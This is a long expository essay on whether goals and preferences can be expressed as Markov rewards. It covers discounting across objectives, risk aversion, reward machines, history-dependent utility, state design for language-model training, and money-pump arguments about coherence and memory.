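One experiment tested how often a set of acceptable policies has no Markov reward, using 200 random sets for each of many settings, mostly in worlds with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward. The share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less similar to each other. These results make it hard to dismiss the counterexamples as rare, but the experiment doesn't show how many ordinary goals are affected, because a random set of policies needn't resemble anything a person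 would want.

In another experiment, an agent crossed a small grid towards a flag while avoiding a fire, and slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. Alice accepted only two very cautious policies. A standard learning method quickly found one of them when it used a reward that the algorithm designed for this task. When it used the usual reward of 1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. So even when a Markov reward for a task exists, it may not be the obvious one.

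### Combining goals with different discounts

The goals discussed so far all refer explicitly to the past. Pitis, Bailey and Ba (2022) argue in *Rational Multi-Objective Agents Must Admit Non-Markov Reward Representations* that an agent can have history-dependent preferences just by combining goals that don't refer to the past.

Suppose an agent has two goals, each with its own Markov reward. Play gives a reward of 0.5 per step with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives a reward of 0.3 per step with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two returns.

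| Plan | Return from play | Return from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The best plan is to play once and then work. But if the agent applies the same ranking again after playing once, that plan still ranks first, so the agent plays again. It keeps putting off work and plays forever, which is the worst plan in the table. Pitis and colleagues connect this to human procrastination.

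Their impossibility result generalises the example. It assumes von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, time consistency (called "dynamic consistency" in the paper) and Pareto indifference. Pareto indifference means that if two lotteries are equally good for every goal, they are equally good for the agent as a whole. When the goals have different discounts, an agent that satisfies these assumptions can't in general have a Markov reward.

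To see why, start with a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Under the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and Pareto indifference, the agent's overall utility is a weighted sum of the utilities of its goals. Here both weights are 1, so U = P + W, where P is the return from play and W the return from work. If we put a step t in front of a continuation τ, we get

U(t·τ) = (reward for t) + 0.5P(τ) + 0.9W(τ).

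A Markov reward requires

U(t·τ) = r(t) + m(t)(P(τ) + W(τ)).

Since the agent can change P and W separately by choosing different continuations, m(t) would have to equal both 0.5 and 0.9.

The agent could use the same discount for both goals, which would restore the Markov reward. But play earns more than work at every step, so the agent would plan to play forever. It would also no longer discount each goal at that goal's own rate.

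Pitis and colleagues instead let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount. After one step of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Another step of play is now worth 0.25 and a step of work 0.27, so the agent starts working, as it planned. Pitis's fuller version, *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), notes that this method needs only one extra number per goal.

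However, the example is weaker evidence for caring about the past than it first appears, because the agent's preferences depend on how much time has passed, not on what it has done. Putting a step of play in front of both "play once, then work" and "work forever" reverses their order, from 3.20 against 3.00 to 3.18 against 3.20. Putting a step of work in front also reverses it, to 2.98 against 3.00. A clock would be enough to account for the agent's preferences, as it was for Millner and Heal's group with mixed discounts. The weights would depend on which steps the agent had taken only if the discounts varied from step to step.

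The remedy also gradually shifts weight toward the patient goal. After ten steps, the weight on play is about 0.3% of the weight on work, and the agent will never play again. Someone who wants to play occasionally needs a different kind of goal. Pitis's 2023 paper includes one that rewards play only if the agent hasn't played in the last N − 1 steps. This goal does depend on what the agent has done, and it seems closer to what most people want from their free time.

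### Risk

An agent that dislikes risk may also have to remember its past. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, chance first gives an agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the two possible first rewards are equally likely. The agent scores each plan by the mean of its total reward minus λ times the variance, where λ measures how much the agent dislikes variation.

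If the agent always chooses 1, its total is 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of its first reward, its total is always 1. This second plan is better when

1 > 1.5 − 0.25λ,

that is, when λ is above 2. Always choosing 0 and repeating the first reward both score worse. The best plan therefore requires the agent to remember its first reward, and no Markov reward makes this plan the only best one.

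The agent violates independence as well as the fifth axiom, to which Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem. They say that a larger state can overcome it. When λ is 3, the agent scores a guaranteed total of 2 at 2 and a guaranteed total of 1 at 1, so it prefers the first. If each is mixed equally with another guaranteed total of 1, the first mixture has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 0.75. The second is still a guaranteed total of 1 and scores 1, so the preference reverses.

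Independence fails because variance isn't linear in the probabilities, whereas expected utility always is. So no utilities for whole trajectories can reproduce this agent's ranking, however much of the past they depend on. If the state recorded the first reward, we could give the agent a reward of 1 for choosing the opposite action. It would then follow the same plan but still wouldn't rank other lotteries the same way.

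The agent here cares about what might have happened, not really about its past. After receiving 1, it turns down another 1 only because it might have received 0. If the first reward had been certain to be 1, it would have taken the second 1 too, although its history would have been the same. Its preferences are memoryless, because putting the same step in front of two lotteries adds the same amount to both means and leaves both variances unchanged, so the order never changes. The agent can still violate temporal indifference, which goes together with memorylessness only when preferences are coherent. Pitis doubts that preferences over trajectories have to satisfy independence, which fits his earlier complaint that a trajectory leaves out what else might have happened. Defending the variance agent this way means arguing against independence, and that argument would be needed even if nobody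 cared about the past.

An agent can also dislike risk coherently, if each extra unit of reward adds less utility than the one before. One example is an agent that maximises the expected square root of its return. It would always take the second 1, because it always prefers more reward. Its preferences depend on the past, unlike the variance agent's, because a gamble that is too risky when it has little reward may be acceptable when it has a lot.

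Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a designer usually can't build this kind of caution into a Markov reward. If two Markov rewards rank all infinite trajectories in the same order and use the same fixed discount of at least 0.5, then one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The standard risk-averse utility functions, including the exponential, logarithmic and quadratic ones, are nonlinear in the return, so no Markov reward with that same discount can represent them.

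The theorem covers every sequence of states and actions, including ones that the world makes impossible. Skalse and Abate note that in a tree-shaped world, where only one path leads to each state, a reward can transform the return in any way. This is possible because each state determines the whole past. They think this exception has little practical value, because the designer would need to know the world in detail and the reward wouldn't carry over to another world.

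The fixed discount matters too. Let G be an undiscounted total, and let u = 1 − e^(−αG) with α above 0, which is a standard risk-averse utility. If the next step earns r, then

u(t·τ) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr)u(τ).

This is the form that the memorylessness theorem requires, with a multiplier of e^(−αr). For example, if α is chosen so that u = 1 − 2^(−G), and route A earns 2 and exit C earns 3, then the utility of AC is 1 − 2^(−5) = 31/32. The formula gives the same answer, since 3/4 + (1/4)(7/8) = 31/32. So an agent can dislike risk and still have coherent, memoryless preferences, provided its attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much reward it already has.

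### Several objectives

Skalse and Abate also study agents with several Markov rewards and a rule for combining them. They ask whether one Markov reward can reproduce the rule's ranking of all policies, not just its favourite, because training in a complex world rarely finds the best policy. They prove that if any Markov reward does this, some weighted sum of the original rewards does it too. Four well-known kinds of rule therefore fail, except in degenerate cases:

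- *Strict priority*: compare the first expected return, and look at the next one only if the first is tied.
- *Maximin*: judge a policy by its lowest expected return.
- *Counting thresholds*: count how many expected returns reach their targets.
- *Constraint first*: raise one expected return to a target, then maximise another.

To give some intuition, they point out that a maximin agent choosing between two kinds of reward may need to know how much of each it already has. This makes the theorem sound like an argument for history-dependent preferences, but it mostly isn't one. All four rules judge a lottery only by its expected returns. If such a rule satisfied the four axioms for all lotteries, then by Harsanyi's theorem it would be a weighted sum, at least with finitely many trajectories. When the rewards share a discount, a weighted sum of them is itself a Markov reward. So a rule of this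 kind that has no Markov reward must violate one of the axioms. (Work and play escape this argument because their discounts differ.)

The parent with two treats shows the difference. If she applies maximin to the expected number of treats, giving both to either child scores 0, but tossing a coin to decide who gets both scores 1, because each child then expects one treat. She is indifferent between the two outcomes but prefers a coin toss between them to either, which violates independence. The original parent, who counts the treats that the children actually receive, scores the coin toss at 0. She has to remember who got the last treat, but her preferences are coherent. Some people think a coin toss is fairer than favouring one child outright, which is an objection to independence.

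Giving one goal strict priority over another violates continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues showed that such preferences can still be memoryless, so they don't support the case that preferences may depend on the past either.

*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies. For the matching task, suppose one score is +1 for route A and −1 for exit C, the other is −1 for A and +1 for C, and a policy passes if both expected totals are at least 0. AC and BD pass, while AD and BC each fail on one score. But a coin toss between AD and BC also passes, although it never produces a match. The scores therefore identify the acceptable deterministic policies but don't represent the matching agent's preferences over lotteries. Bowling and colleagues make the general point that using several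 rewards to express more than one reward can violates at least one axiom.

### What the agent could have done

The last class of tasks that Skalse and Abate consider, which they call modal, concerns what is possible. For example, "You should always be able to return to the start" requires an agent to preserve its ability to go back, whether or not it does. A modal reward depends on the state, the action and the world's transition probabilities, which determine what is possible.

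An ordinary Markov reward can do the same job in any one world. The designer works out which states have no way back and penalises entering them. If exit C leads to a one-way road, the agent is penalised for taking it after either route, so it doesn't need to remember anything. But if someone opens a road back from C, the same reward penalises the agent for no reason. Skalse and Abate prove that no single Markov reward works in every world unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible.

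They regard this as a serious limitation, since the point of reinforcement learning is often to have an agent pursue a task in an unknown world. Abel, Dabney and colleagues found something similar for their three kinds of task. Some of these tasks have a Markov reward in each of several worlds, but no single reward works in all of them. Both results are good reasons to doubt that a fixed reward can express the same goal in different worlds, but neither is about memory.

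### Which examples are coherent

| Preference | Coherent? | Memoryless? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a promise, taking turns, voting exactly once | Yes | No |
| Work and play with different discounts | Yes | No, but a clock is enough |
| Expected square root of the return | Yes | No |
| Expected exponential utility of an undiscounted total | Yes | Yes |
| Being able to return, in one known world | Yes | Yes |
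| Mean minus a variance penalty, on an undiscounted total | No, violates independence | Yes, though the best plan may need memory |
| Maximin or thresholds on expected returns | No, violates independence | Not in general |
| Strict priority between expected returns | No, violates continuity | Yes |
| Preference about an unreachable state | Not a preference over lotteries | Does not apply |

A verbal description of a goal often doesn't settle which row it belongs in. "Treat the children equally" and "avoid risk" each have a coherent version and an incoherent one. An agent's preferences are coherent if it gives each complete trajectory a value without using any probabilities and then averages those values by probability, even if the values depend on every detail of the past. By this test, the parent who counts actual treats has coherent preferences, unlike the parent who counts expected treats.

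## Whether adding the past to the state settles the dispute

Someone who thinks a Markov reward can express any sensible goal can answer the examples of the matching agent and the parent who takes turns by saying that the state is incomplete. If the agent cares about its route, the state at the junction should include the route. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding more of the past to the state when a goal doesn't fit their axioms. Bowling and colleagues note that later work resolved the matching counterexample with a simple procedure for constructing states. This reply is mathematically sound, but it's less clear whether someone who makes it is defending the assumption that the past doesn't matter or giving it up.

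### Splitting the junction

Replace the junction with two states, "junction after A" and "junction after B". Each exit can now have a different reward in each state:

| | Exit C | Exit D |
|---|---|---|
| Junction after A | 1 | 0 |
| Junction after B | 0 | 1 |

If both routes earn 0, then AC and BD total 1, and AD and BC total 0. These totals are the matching agent's utilities, which no Markov reward on the original states could reproduce. For the traveller who wants a trip all of one kind, the four rewards would be 1, 0, 0.3 and 0.8.

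Both agents' preferences are also memoryless on the new states, because routes A and B now end in different states.

The split also changes which policies count as memoryless. The original states allow four deterministic memoryless policies, and the new ones allow eight, including "C after A, D after B". Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked whether a reward on the given states could express a task, which is a different question from whether a reward on larger states could.

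The difference matters in practice if the agent can't observe the larger state. Bowling and colleagues allow a designer to observe more than the agent does. Suppose chance picks the route with equal probability. The designer sees the route and gives a reward of 1 for a matching exit, but the agent sees only that it has reached the junction. The reward is then Markov in what the designer sees but not in what the agent sees. Each exit matches half the time, so no policy available to the agent averages more than 0.5, while an agent that could see its route would get 1 every time.

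### The whole history as the state

Splitting states in this way works for every coherent preference if we split them far enough. Let the state be the complete history so far, and give the empty history a utility of 0. The reward that Bowling and colleagues defined from the utility function, u(h followed by t) − u(h), is now Markov, because h is the state before step t, and h followed by t is the state after it. If h₀ is the empty history and hₙ is the history after n steps, the rewards add up to

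[u(h₁) − u(h₀)] + [u(h₂) − u(h₁)] + … + [u(hₙ) − u(hₙ₋₁)] = u(hₙ).

Everything in between cancels. Every trajectory's return therefore equals its utility, and every lottery's expected return equals its expected utility.

A fixed discount doesn't prevent this, at least for finite trajectories. The history includes the number of steps taken, so scaling up the reward can cancel the discount. With γ = 0.9, the reward for taking exit C after route A would be 1/0.9, or about 1.11, instead of 1.

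The sum has the form φ(end) − φ(start), where the potential function φ is u. On the original states, only path-oblivious preferences have this form, and path-obliviousness is the strictest of Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's three conditions. Gymnastics is their example of an activity that fails this condition, but it passes if the final state includes every movement of the routine, because two different routines then never end in the same state. When the states are whole histories, every coherent preference meets all three conditions, so the conditions no longer distinguish the matching agent from an agent that adds up fixed rewards.

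Incoherent preferences, such as those of the agent that penalises variance, remain incoherent.

### The cost of remembering everything

Memorylessness rules something out only when two different histories end in the same state. If the state is the whole history, this never happens, so memorylessness is true by definition.

No state recurs, either. A driver who passes the same junction every morning is in a new state each time, because her history is one day longer. This is a problem for learning methods that rely on repetition, such as tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate of the value of each action in each state. Its convergence theorem requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, but an agent that never starts over can visit a full history only once.

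Even if the agent can start over, the formalism doesn't carry what the agent learns in one state over to another. An agent that finds exit C closed after taking route A has learned nothing about exit C after route B. A person would guess that it's closed after route B too, and a neural network might generalise in the same way. Both would be treating the two histories as similar, but the Markov property doesn't determine which histories are similar.

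The number of possible histories grows quickly. Suppose the parent gives one treat a week to one of her two children for 20 weeks. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible sequences, and a learner that tried one every minute would need about two years to try them all. But if the parent cares only about how many treats the worse-off child gets, she needs only a tally of the older child's treats, which has 21 possible values at the end. If we also count the states along the way, there are 2,097,151 histories but only 231 combinations of week and tally.

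The reward is also simple when the state includes a tally. A treat earns 1 if it goes to a child who is behind and 0 otherwise, so the total is the number of treats the worse-off child receives.

### Reward machines

A designer can therefore add a limited summary of the past to the state instead of all of it. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a general way to do this. A reward machine has a finite set of memory states and runs alongside the world. After each of the agent's steps:

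1. A labelling function reports which relevant events have just happened.
2. The current memory state determines the reward for the step.
3. The machine moves to a new memory state, which depends on the old one and the reported events.

In one of their examples, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on any decorations. The machine starts in a state that means "no coffee yet" and moves to "has coffee" when the robot picks up coffee. Reaching the office earns 1 in the "has coffee" state and nothing before that. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. This reward is Markov if the state includes both the robot's location and the machine's state, but not if it includes only the location. The matching agent's machine needs to record only which route the agent took.

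A reward machine has finite memory, so it can't keep an unlimited count. Toro Icarte and colleagues give the number of visits to a state as an example of what it can't track. If the can-collecting robot's owner minds each rescue more than the last, without end, no reward machine can express this. If the owner's annoyance stops growing after the tenth rescue, a machine with eleven memory states is enough. The parent's tally also fits, because it stops at 20.

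Reward machines also recover some of the learning that full histories lose. An ordinary learner treats each combination of location and memory state separately, so a robot that reaches the office without coffee learns only that going to the office is a poor way to get coffee. Toro Icarte and colleagues' method also calculates what the same movement would have earned in every other memory state, so the robot learns how to reach the office for when it does have coffee. This works because the machine's memory affects the reward but not how the robot moves. Combined with tabular Q-learning, the method still converges to an optimal policy if the robot visits every combination of state and action infinitely often.

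A standard reward machine outputs fixed numbers, so it can't describe noisy rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) replaces those numbers with probability distributions. This doesn't change which coherent preferences a machine can represent, since only the average reward affects expected return.

The designer can learn the summary instead of choosing it by hand. Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, learn reward machines from data without a ready-made list of relevant events. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) presents an algorithm that can learn a reward machine from preferences between sequences. Either method can reveal that an agent's reward depends on its route, even if no one suspected it.

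### Deriving the memory from the preferences

In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, William Haskell asks how much of the past is needed to represent a person's preferences. In his model, a person chooses how much to consume in each of a fixed number of periods, while the state of the world changes as a Markov process. At each date, the person can compare any combination of history and future plan with any other.

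*Time consistency*, which Haskell calls dynamic consistency, here applies to two plans that begin with the same consumption today. If the person will like the rest of the first plan at least as much as the rest of the second, whatever state comes next, they must like the first plan at least as much as the second today. The axiom only connects preferences along the same history, so the matching agent satisfies it.

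Under *weak separability*, today's consumption can't change how a person weighs the next period's risks. For a driver, the choice of route can stand in for today's consumption. After route A, she prefers a plan that turns out very well in dry weather and badly in rain to one that turns out fairly well in both. Between two plans for route B that are exactly as good in each kind of weather as these two, she must again prefer the riskier one.

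The plans after the two routes can use different exits. Exit C after A is as good for the matching agent as exit D after B, so weak separability lets us exchange them. Memorylessness requires the agent to rank the *same continuations* the same way after both routes, whereas weak separability requires this only for *equally good continuations*. The matching agent can therefore satisfy weak separability while violating memorylessness.

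Together with Haskell's other axioms and a technical assumption, these give a step-by-step formula for the value of consuming c and then following plan f after history h:

U(h, c then f) = W(h, c, M(h, the values of f in each possible next state)).

M turns the uncertain future into a single number, and W combines this number with today's consumption. If M is an average and W adds a reward to a positive multiple of that average, we get the memorylessness theorem's formula, except that the reward and multiplier can depend on the history. M can also give an uncertain future a lower number than the average, so the theorem that uses M and W covers some preferences that violate independence.

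Haskell then combines histories that the person has no reason to distinguish. Two histories can share a memory state if

- they end in the same physical state,
- every future plan has the same value after both, and
- they can still share a memory state after any further step that both have in common.

Haskell proves that this is the smallest memory that supports the step-by-step formula, given the chosen utilities. Any other memory that supports the formula must distinguish at least the same histories. The matching agent needs two memory states at the junction because exit C is worth 1 after A and 0 after B.

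Evaluating plans can require more memory than choosing between them. Suppose an agent earns 2 for reaching a junction by route A or 1 for route B, then 3 for leaving by exit C or 0 for exit D. It always takes C, so it can choose well without remembering its route. But if it still counts the reward for its route at the junction, taking C gives a total of 5 after A and 4 after B, so the two histories can't share a memory state. They can share one if the agent counts only rewards still to come.

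Sometimes a single number can summarise a long past. In one of Haskell's examples, a person enjoys consumption only to the extent that it exceeds a habit level, which moves towards whatever they have been consuming:

new habit = α × old habit + (1 − α) × consumption.

If α = ½, the habit starts at 4 and consumption is 8 in every period, consumption exceeds the habit by 4 in the first period, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. The person needs to know the current habit level but not the individual amounts that led to it.

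Apart from preferences, the state may also need to include the past because it affects what a person can do. If exit D opens only for drivers who bought a ticket on route A, the state must include the ticket even if the driver doesn't care about tickets. Haskell notes that the state must grow in such cases. If what the person can do depends only on the enlarged state, and some standard regularity conditions hold, a policy based on that state can do as well as any policy based on the full history.

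### What the choice of state decides

A designer who chooses a state has already decided which differences between histories can affect the reward. In the parent's case, suppose the state always includes the week. The designer can add more or less of the past to it:

| Added to the state | Possible values after 20 weeks | A goal the reward can express |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | Odd weeks for the older child, even weeks for the younger |
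| Who had the last treat | 2 | Never the same child twice in a row |
| The older child's tally | 21 | As many treats as possible for the worse-off child |
| Every treat in order | 1,048,576 | Any coherent preference over the sequences |

The wrong summary of the past can lead to the wrong behaviour even if the reward looks sensible. Suppose the parent wants equal totals, but the designer includes only who had the last treat in the state and rewards alternation. If the older child gets the first two treats by mistake, an agent that maximises this reward will alternate for the remaining 18 weeks, leaving the older child with 11 treats and the younger with 9. If the state had included a tally, the agent would have corrected the mistake.

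A larger summary isn't necessarily better for a given goal. The tally doesn't show who had the last treat, so a parent who wants to equalize totals and avoid repeats needs both. That gives 40 possible combinations after 20 weeks, still far fewer than a million.

### Text so far as the state

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning often define the state as all the text so far. Each action adds one token, a word or part of a word, to that text to form the new state. Within a single response, the state therefore consists of the prompt and the complete history of what the model has written.

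Developers often give one score to a whole response. If the state includes all the text so far, this score is a Markov reward, even when it depends on whether the last sentence contradicts the first. Every token earns 0 except the last, which earns the score, and the state at that point contains everything the score depends on. Any way of scoring complete responses has a Markov reward of this kind, so if we know only that developers trained a model on a Markov reward, we know almost nothing about what earns a high reward.

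The number of states is also enormous. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. Training can sample many responses to the same prompt, but it will visit only a tiny fraction of the states. The model has to generalise from the responses it has produced to others that resemble them, and the choice of state doesn't determine how it does so.

Memorylessness can become a real restriction again in longer conversations. Suppose a model promises in its first reply to avoid a topic, and a grader scores each later reply without seeing the earlier ones. The total score can't penalise the model for breaking its promise, even though the promise is still in the model's own state. A grader that reads the whole conversation can penalise the broken promise.

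The text may also omit things that affect the score. For example, a model that uses software tools may delete a file, and the system may later remove that step from the text to save space. If the final score depends on whether the model deleted the file, the reward is no longer Markov in the remaining text.

### When memorylessness is a substantive claim

Memorylessness is a substantive claim when we choose the state for some independent reason and the claim could then be false. We might choose the state because it is what the agent can observe, what it has room to store, or what is needed to predict the world. The junction is a state of this kind.

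If we instead add to the state whatever the agent turns out to care about, memorylessness is just a result of how we define states. Defining them this way can be useful, because it lets us apply standard methods for planning and learning. But no choice the agent makes could count as evidence against memorylessness, since we could always split another state according to what happened before it.

A limited summary falls between these cases. Saying that a parent's preferences are memoryless given the week and a tally implies that the order of the earlier treats doesn't matter to her, and she could show us that it does. The claim gets stronger as the summary combines more histories.

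The reply to the matching agent therefore creates a problem for anyone who also wants to draw conclusions from memorylessness. On the original states, memorylessness let us infer something about an agent's preferences after route B from its choice after route A. Once we split the junction, we can no longer make that inference.

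## Memory in money-pump arguments for coherence

The representation theorems assume the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The best-known defence of these axioms is the money-pump argument, which is meant to show that an agent with incoherent preferences can pay for something it could have kept for free. A common objection is that the argument works only on agents with no memory. If the objection were right, the case for coherence would already assume that the past doesn't matter, and it would be odd to accept that case while rejecting memorylessness.

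### A cycle and two ways out

Gustafsson's standard example is a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. When she can't taste a difference, she prefers less sugar. But she can tell one lump from three, and prefers the sweeter cup. So she prefers one lump to two, two lumps to three, and three lumps to one.

She starts with cup 1. A trader offers her cup 3 for it, then cup 2 for cup 3, and finally cup 1 for cup 2 and a few cents. She prefers what the trader offers each time, so she accepts each time and ends up where she began, with less money. (The price has to be low enough that she still prefers cup 1 at that price, which we can call cup 1⁻, to cup 2.)

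This works only if she treats every trade as her last. If she knows all three offers in advance and reasons backwards from the end, she makes the first swap, refuses the second and pays nothing. At the third offer, she would swap cup 2 for cup 1⁻, so accepting the second would leave her with cup 1⁻. She prefers to keep cup 3, so she would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore leaves her with cup 3, which she prefers to cup 1.

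Memory seems to give her another way to avoid the money pump. Even if she accepts the first two offers without thinking, she can recall at the third that she used to have cup 1 for free, and refuse to buy it back. But she would then keep cup 2 despite preferring cup 1⁻, and it is less clear that she has a reason to do that.

Gustafsson agrees that the standard pump fails. He thinks a pump is evidence of irrationality only if the agent knows the whole set-up beforehand, because anyone can lose money to a trader who knows more.

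### A pump that works on planners

He therefore changes the offers. The drinker again starts with cup 1, but now the deal ends as soon as she accepts anything:

1. Pay a few cents and keep cup 1.
2. Swap cup 1 for cup 2.
3. Swap cup 1 for cup 3.

If she refuses all three, she keeps cup 1 for free. But at the third offer she would take cup 3, since she prefers it to cup 1. At the second offer, she would be choosing between cup 2 and cup 3, and she would take cup 2. So at the first offer she is choosing between cup 1⁻ and cup 2, and she pays.

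This time, planning ahead leads her to pay instead of protecting her. If small changes in her wealth don't affect her preferences, the trader can repeat the scheme until she pays more than a million dollars. Gustafsson blames the cycle in her preferences, not her first choice, which is sensible given what she expects to do later. He also assumes that if preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation, so it doesn't matter whether she ever meets such a trader.

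The drinker can have a perfect memory. If she reached the third offer, she would remember both refusals and still take cup 3, because she prefers it to cup 1 and nothing she remembers affects that preference.

The argument does need decision-tree separability, the principle that whether an option is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. If she could treat her plan to refuse everything as a reason to keep cup 1 at the third offer, she could predict that she would keep it and would have no reason to pay at the start.

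### Risks already taken

Separability plays a similar role in Gustafsson's argument for independence. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 1/2 chance of $3 million, but prefers a 1/3 chance of $3 million to a 2/3 chance of $1 million. These preferences violate independence, because mixing each option in the first pair with the same 1/3 chance of nothing produces the second pair.

She holds a ticket with a two-in-three chance of reaching a final round, where she would have an even chance of winning $3 million. A trader offers to leave her alone for a small fee. If she refuses and reaches the final round, the trader will offer her $1 million in exchange for that even chance, and she knows she would accept. Refusing to pay the fee therefore gives her a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she likes less than her ticket minus the fee. So she pays, although she could have kept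 the ticket for free by refusing both offers.

This assumes that in the final round she will compare only the million and the even chance. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects that way of choosing for people with such preferences. In his view, a risk that someone has borne has been consumed but is still relevant. The ticket holder has already run a one-in-three risk of getting nothing. If she counts that risk, she can rank her options in the final round as she ranked the corresponding plans at the start. She then turns down the million, and the pump fails.

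The same reply also works for a parent who would rather toss a coin to decide which child gets both treats than give them to either child outright. If she considered only what was still possible after the coin landed, she would want to toss again every time. But she can take the earlier toss into account and give the treats to the winner.

In *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) gives a more general defence of agents who carry out their plans. According to *Do Dynamic-Choice "Exploitation" Arguments Justify the Standard Rationality Axioms of Decision Theory?*, he questions two premises in arguments of this kind, separability and plan reduction. Plan reduction is the requirement that an agent value a plan exactly as it values the lottery the plan produces. His alternative is resolute choice, in which the agent settles on a plan and follows it, even at points where it would have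 chosen differently without the plan. One can think of this as cooperation between an agent's earlier and later selves, which leaves the agent better off by its own standards than if each self acted alone.

Some people reject separability because they think an agent should follow whatever policy it would have wanted before it learned which branch of the tree it was in. This view is called updatelessness, and the essay *On Money-Pump Arguments* uses it to object to Gustafsson. On this view, the agent is also choosing on behalf of its counterparts in the other branches, so those branches still matter after it can no longer reach them.

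### The case against sticking to a plan

Gustafsson's main reason for separability is that only the options still open to an agent should guide its choice, so an option it gave up earlier is a sunk cost. To defend this, he goes through six accounts of how a resolute agent might carry out the plan "refuse every offer".

| How the agent sticks to the plan | The objection |
|---|---|
| It follows the plan although it prefers to deviate. | Its preferences already cover everything it cares about, so it has no reason to choose against them. |
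| It changes its preferences to fit the plan. | If it has to give up its preferences to escape the pump, something was wrong with them. |
| Adopting the plan makes it unable to deviate. | People can usually break their plans. A real way of binding oneself would be an extra option, and it could cost too much. |
| It has a second-order preference for being steadfast. | This belongs among its ordinary preferences, which the axioms already cover. |
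| It counts sticking to the plan as part of the outcome. | The reasons for the plan no longer apply, so it is irrational to care about the plan for its own sake. |
| It follows the plan unless it prefers not to. | This doesn't help the coffee drinker, who prefers cup 3 at the last offer. Where it does help, deviating isn't irrational. |

The natural reply to the first objection is that the drinker does better with the plan, because she would save the fee if she could rely on herself to keep cup 1. Gustafsson answers that this is a good reason to adopt the plan but not to follow it at the last offer. By then, her alternative to cup 1 is cup 3, which she prefers, and not the fee she would have paid without a plan.

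*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) comes to a similar view. It accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but denies that rationality requires resoluteness. It suggests judging the rationality of each action separately rather than the rationality of the whole sequence. It also questions whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational.

These replies seem strong against the coffee drinker, since by her own account she cares only about sugar and money. They are less convincing against the ticket holder. She may care about the risks she has run, in which case "a million after risking nothing" and "a million after risking a third" are different outcomes for her. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) turns this into a dilemma. If an agent's attitude to risk is one of its ultimate ends, we can't show that its choices over time are irrational. If the attitude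 matters only as a means to good outcomes, the agent can avoid the bad sequences of choices without changing its preferences to fit expected utility.

Gustafsson restricts how outcomes may be described, because otherwise we could reconcile every sequence of choices with every axiom by describing the outcomes in more detail, much as we can make any preference memoryless by splitting states. He proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if an agent may rationally prefer one to the other. He thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having stuck to a plan or being the victim of a money pump. He acknowledges that this makes the theory depend on a judgement about what people may reasonably care about.

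### Incomplete preferences

Memory seems to help most with completeness. Suppose a collector can have a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album. She doesn't prefer either, and she isn't indifferent, because she still wouldn't prefer the album if the egg cost her a dollar. Let A be the egg, A⁻ the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. (The letters don't stand for routes here.) She prefers A to A⁻, but has no preference between B and either of them.

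She starts with A. A trader offers to swap it for B, and then to swap B for A⁻. She doesn't prefer to refuse either offer, so she might accept both and end up with A⁻ when she could have kept A.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that nothing forces her to do this. She can make it a rule never to choose an option she likes less than one she turned down earlier. Having given up A, she then can't take A⁻, so she keeps the album. Unlike the coffee drinker, she doesn't have to choose against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer A⁻ to B.

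Thornley also argues that the rule against choosing anything worse than an option she has turned down will never force the agent to act against her preferences. This holds as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance and she can reason backwards. At least one remaining option is always compatible with the rule, because if turning something down would leave her with only worse options, she would foresee this and not turn it down. Now suppose two options remain. If the rule excluded the one she preferred, then by transitivity the other would also be worse than what she had turned down. The rule would then exclude both, which cannot happen if at least one option is always compatible with it.

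Foreknowledge matters here because she can't follow the rule if she gives up the egg for a promised album and the trader then leaves her with only A⁻ or something worse. In that case, though, we can blame her loss on the trader's lie rather than on her preferences.

Gustafsson has a stronger pump for completeness. Let A⁼ be the egg minus two dollars, and B⁻ the album minus a dollar, and suppose she has no preference between any version of the egg and any version of the album. She starts with the egg and gets four offers, each of which ends the deal if she accepts:

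1. Pay a dollar and keep the egg (A⁻).
2. Pay two dollars and keep the egg (A⁼).
3. Swap the egg for the album (B).
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay a dollar (B⁻).

If she refuses them all, she keeps A. At the fourth offer, she could rationally take either A or B⁻. Gustafsson argues that she should therefore accept the third and get B, because going on might leave her with B⁻, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything she prefers to B. So at the second offer, she faces a choice between A⁼ and B and could take either. She therefore accepts the first offer and pays a dollar for the egg she already had, because going on might leave her with A⁼, which is worse than A⁻, and can't lead to anything she prefers to A⁻.

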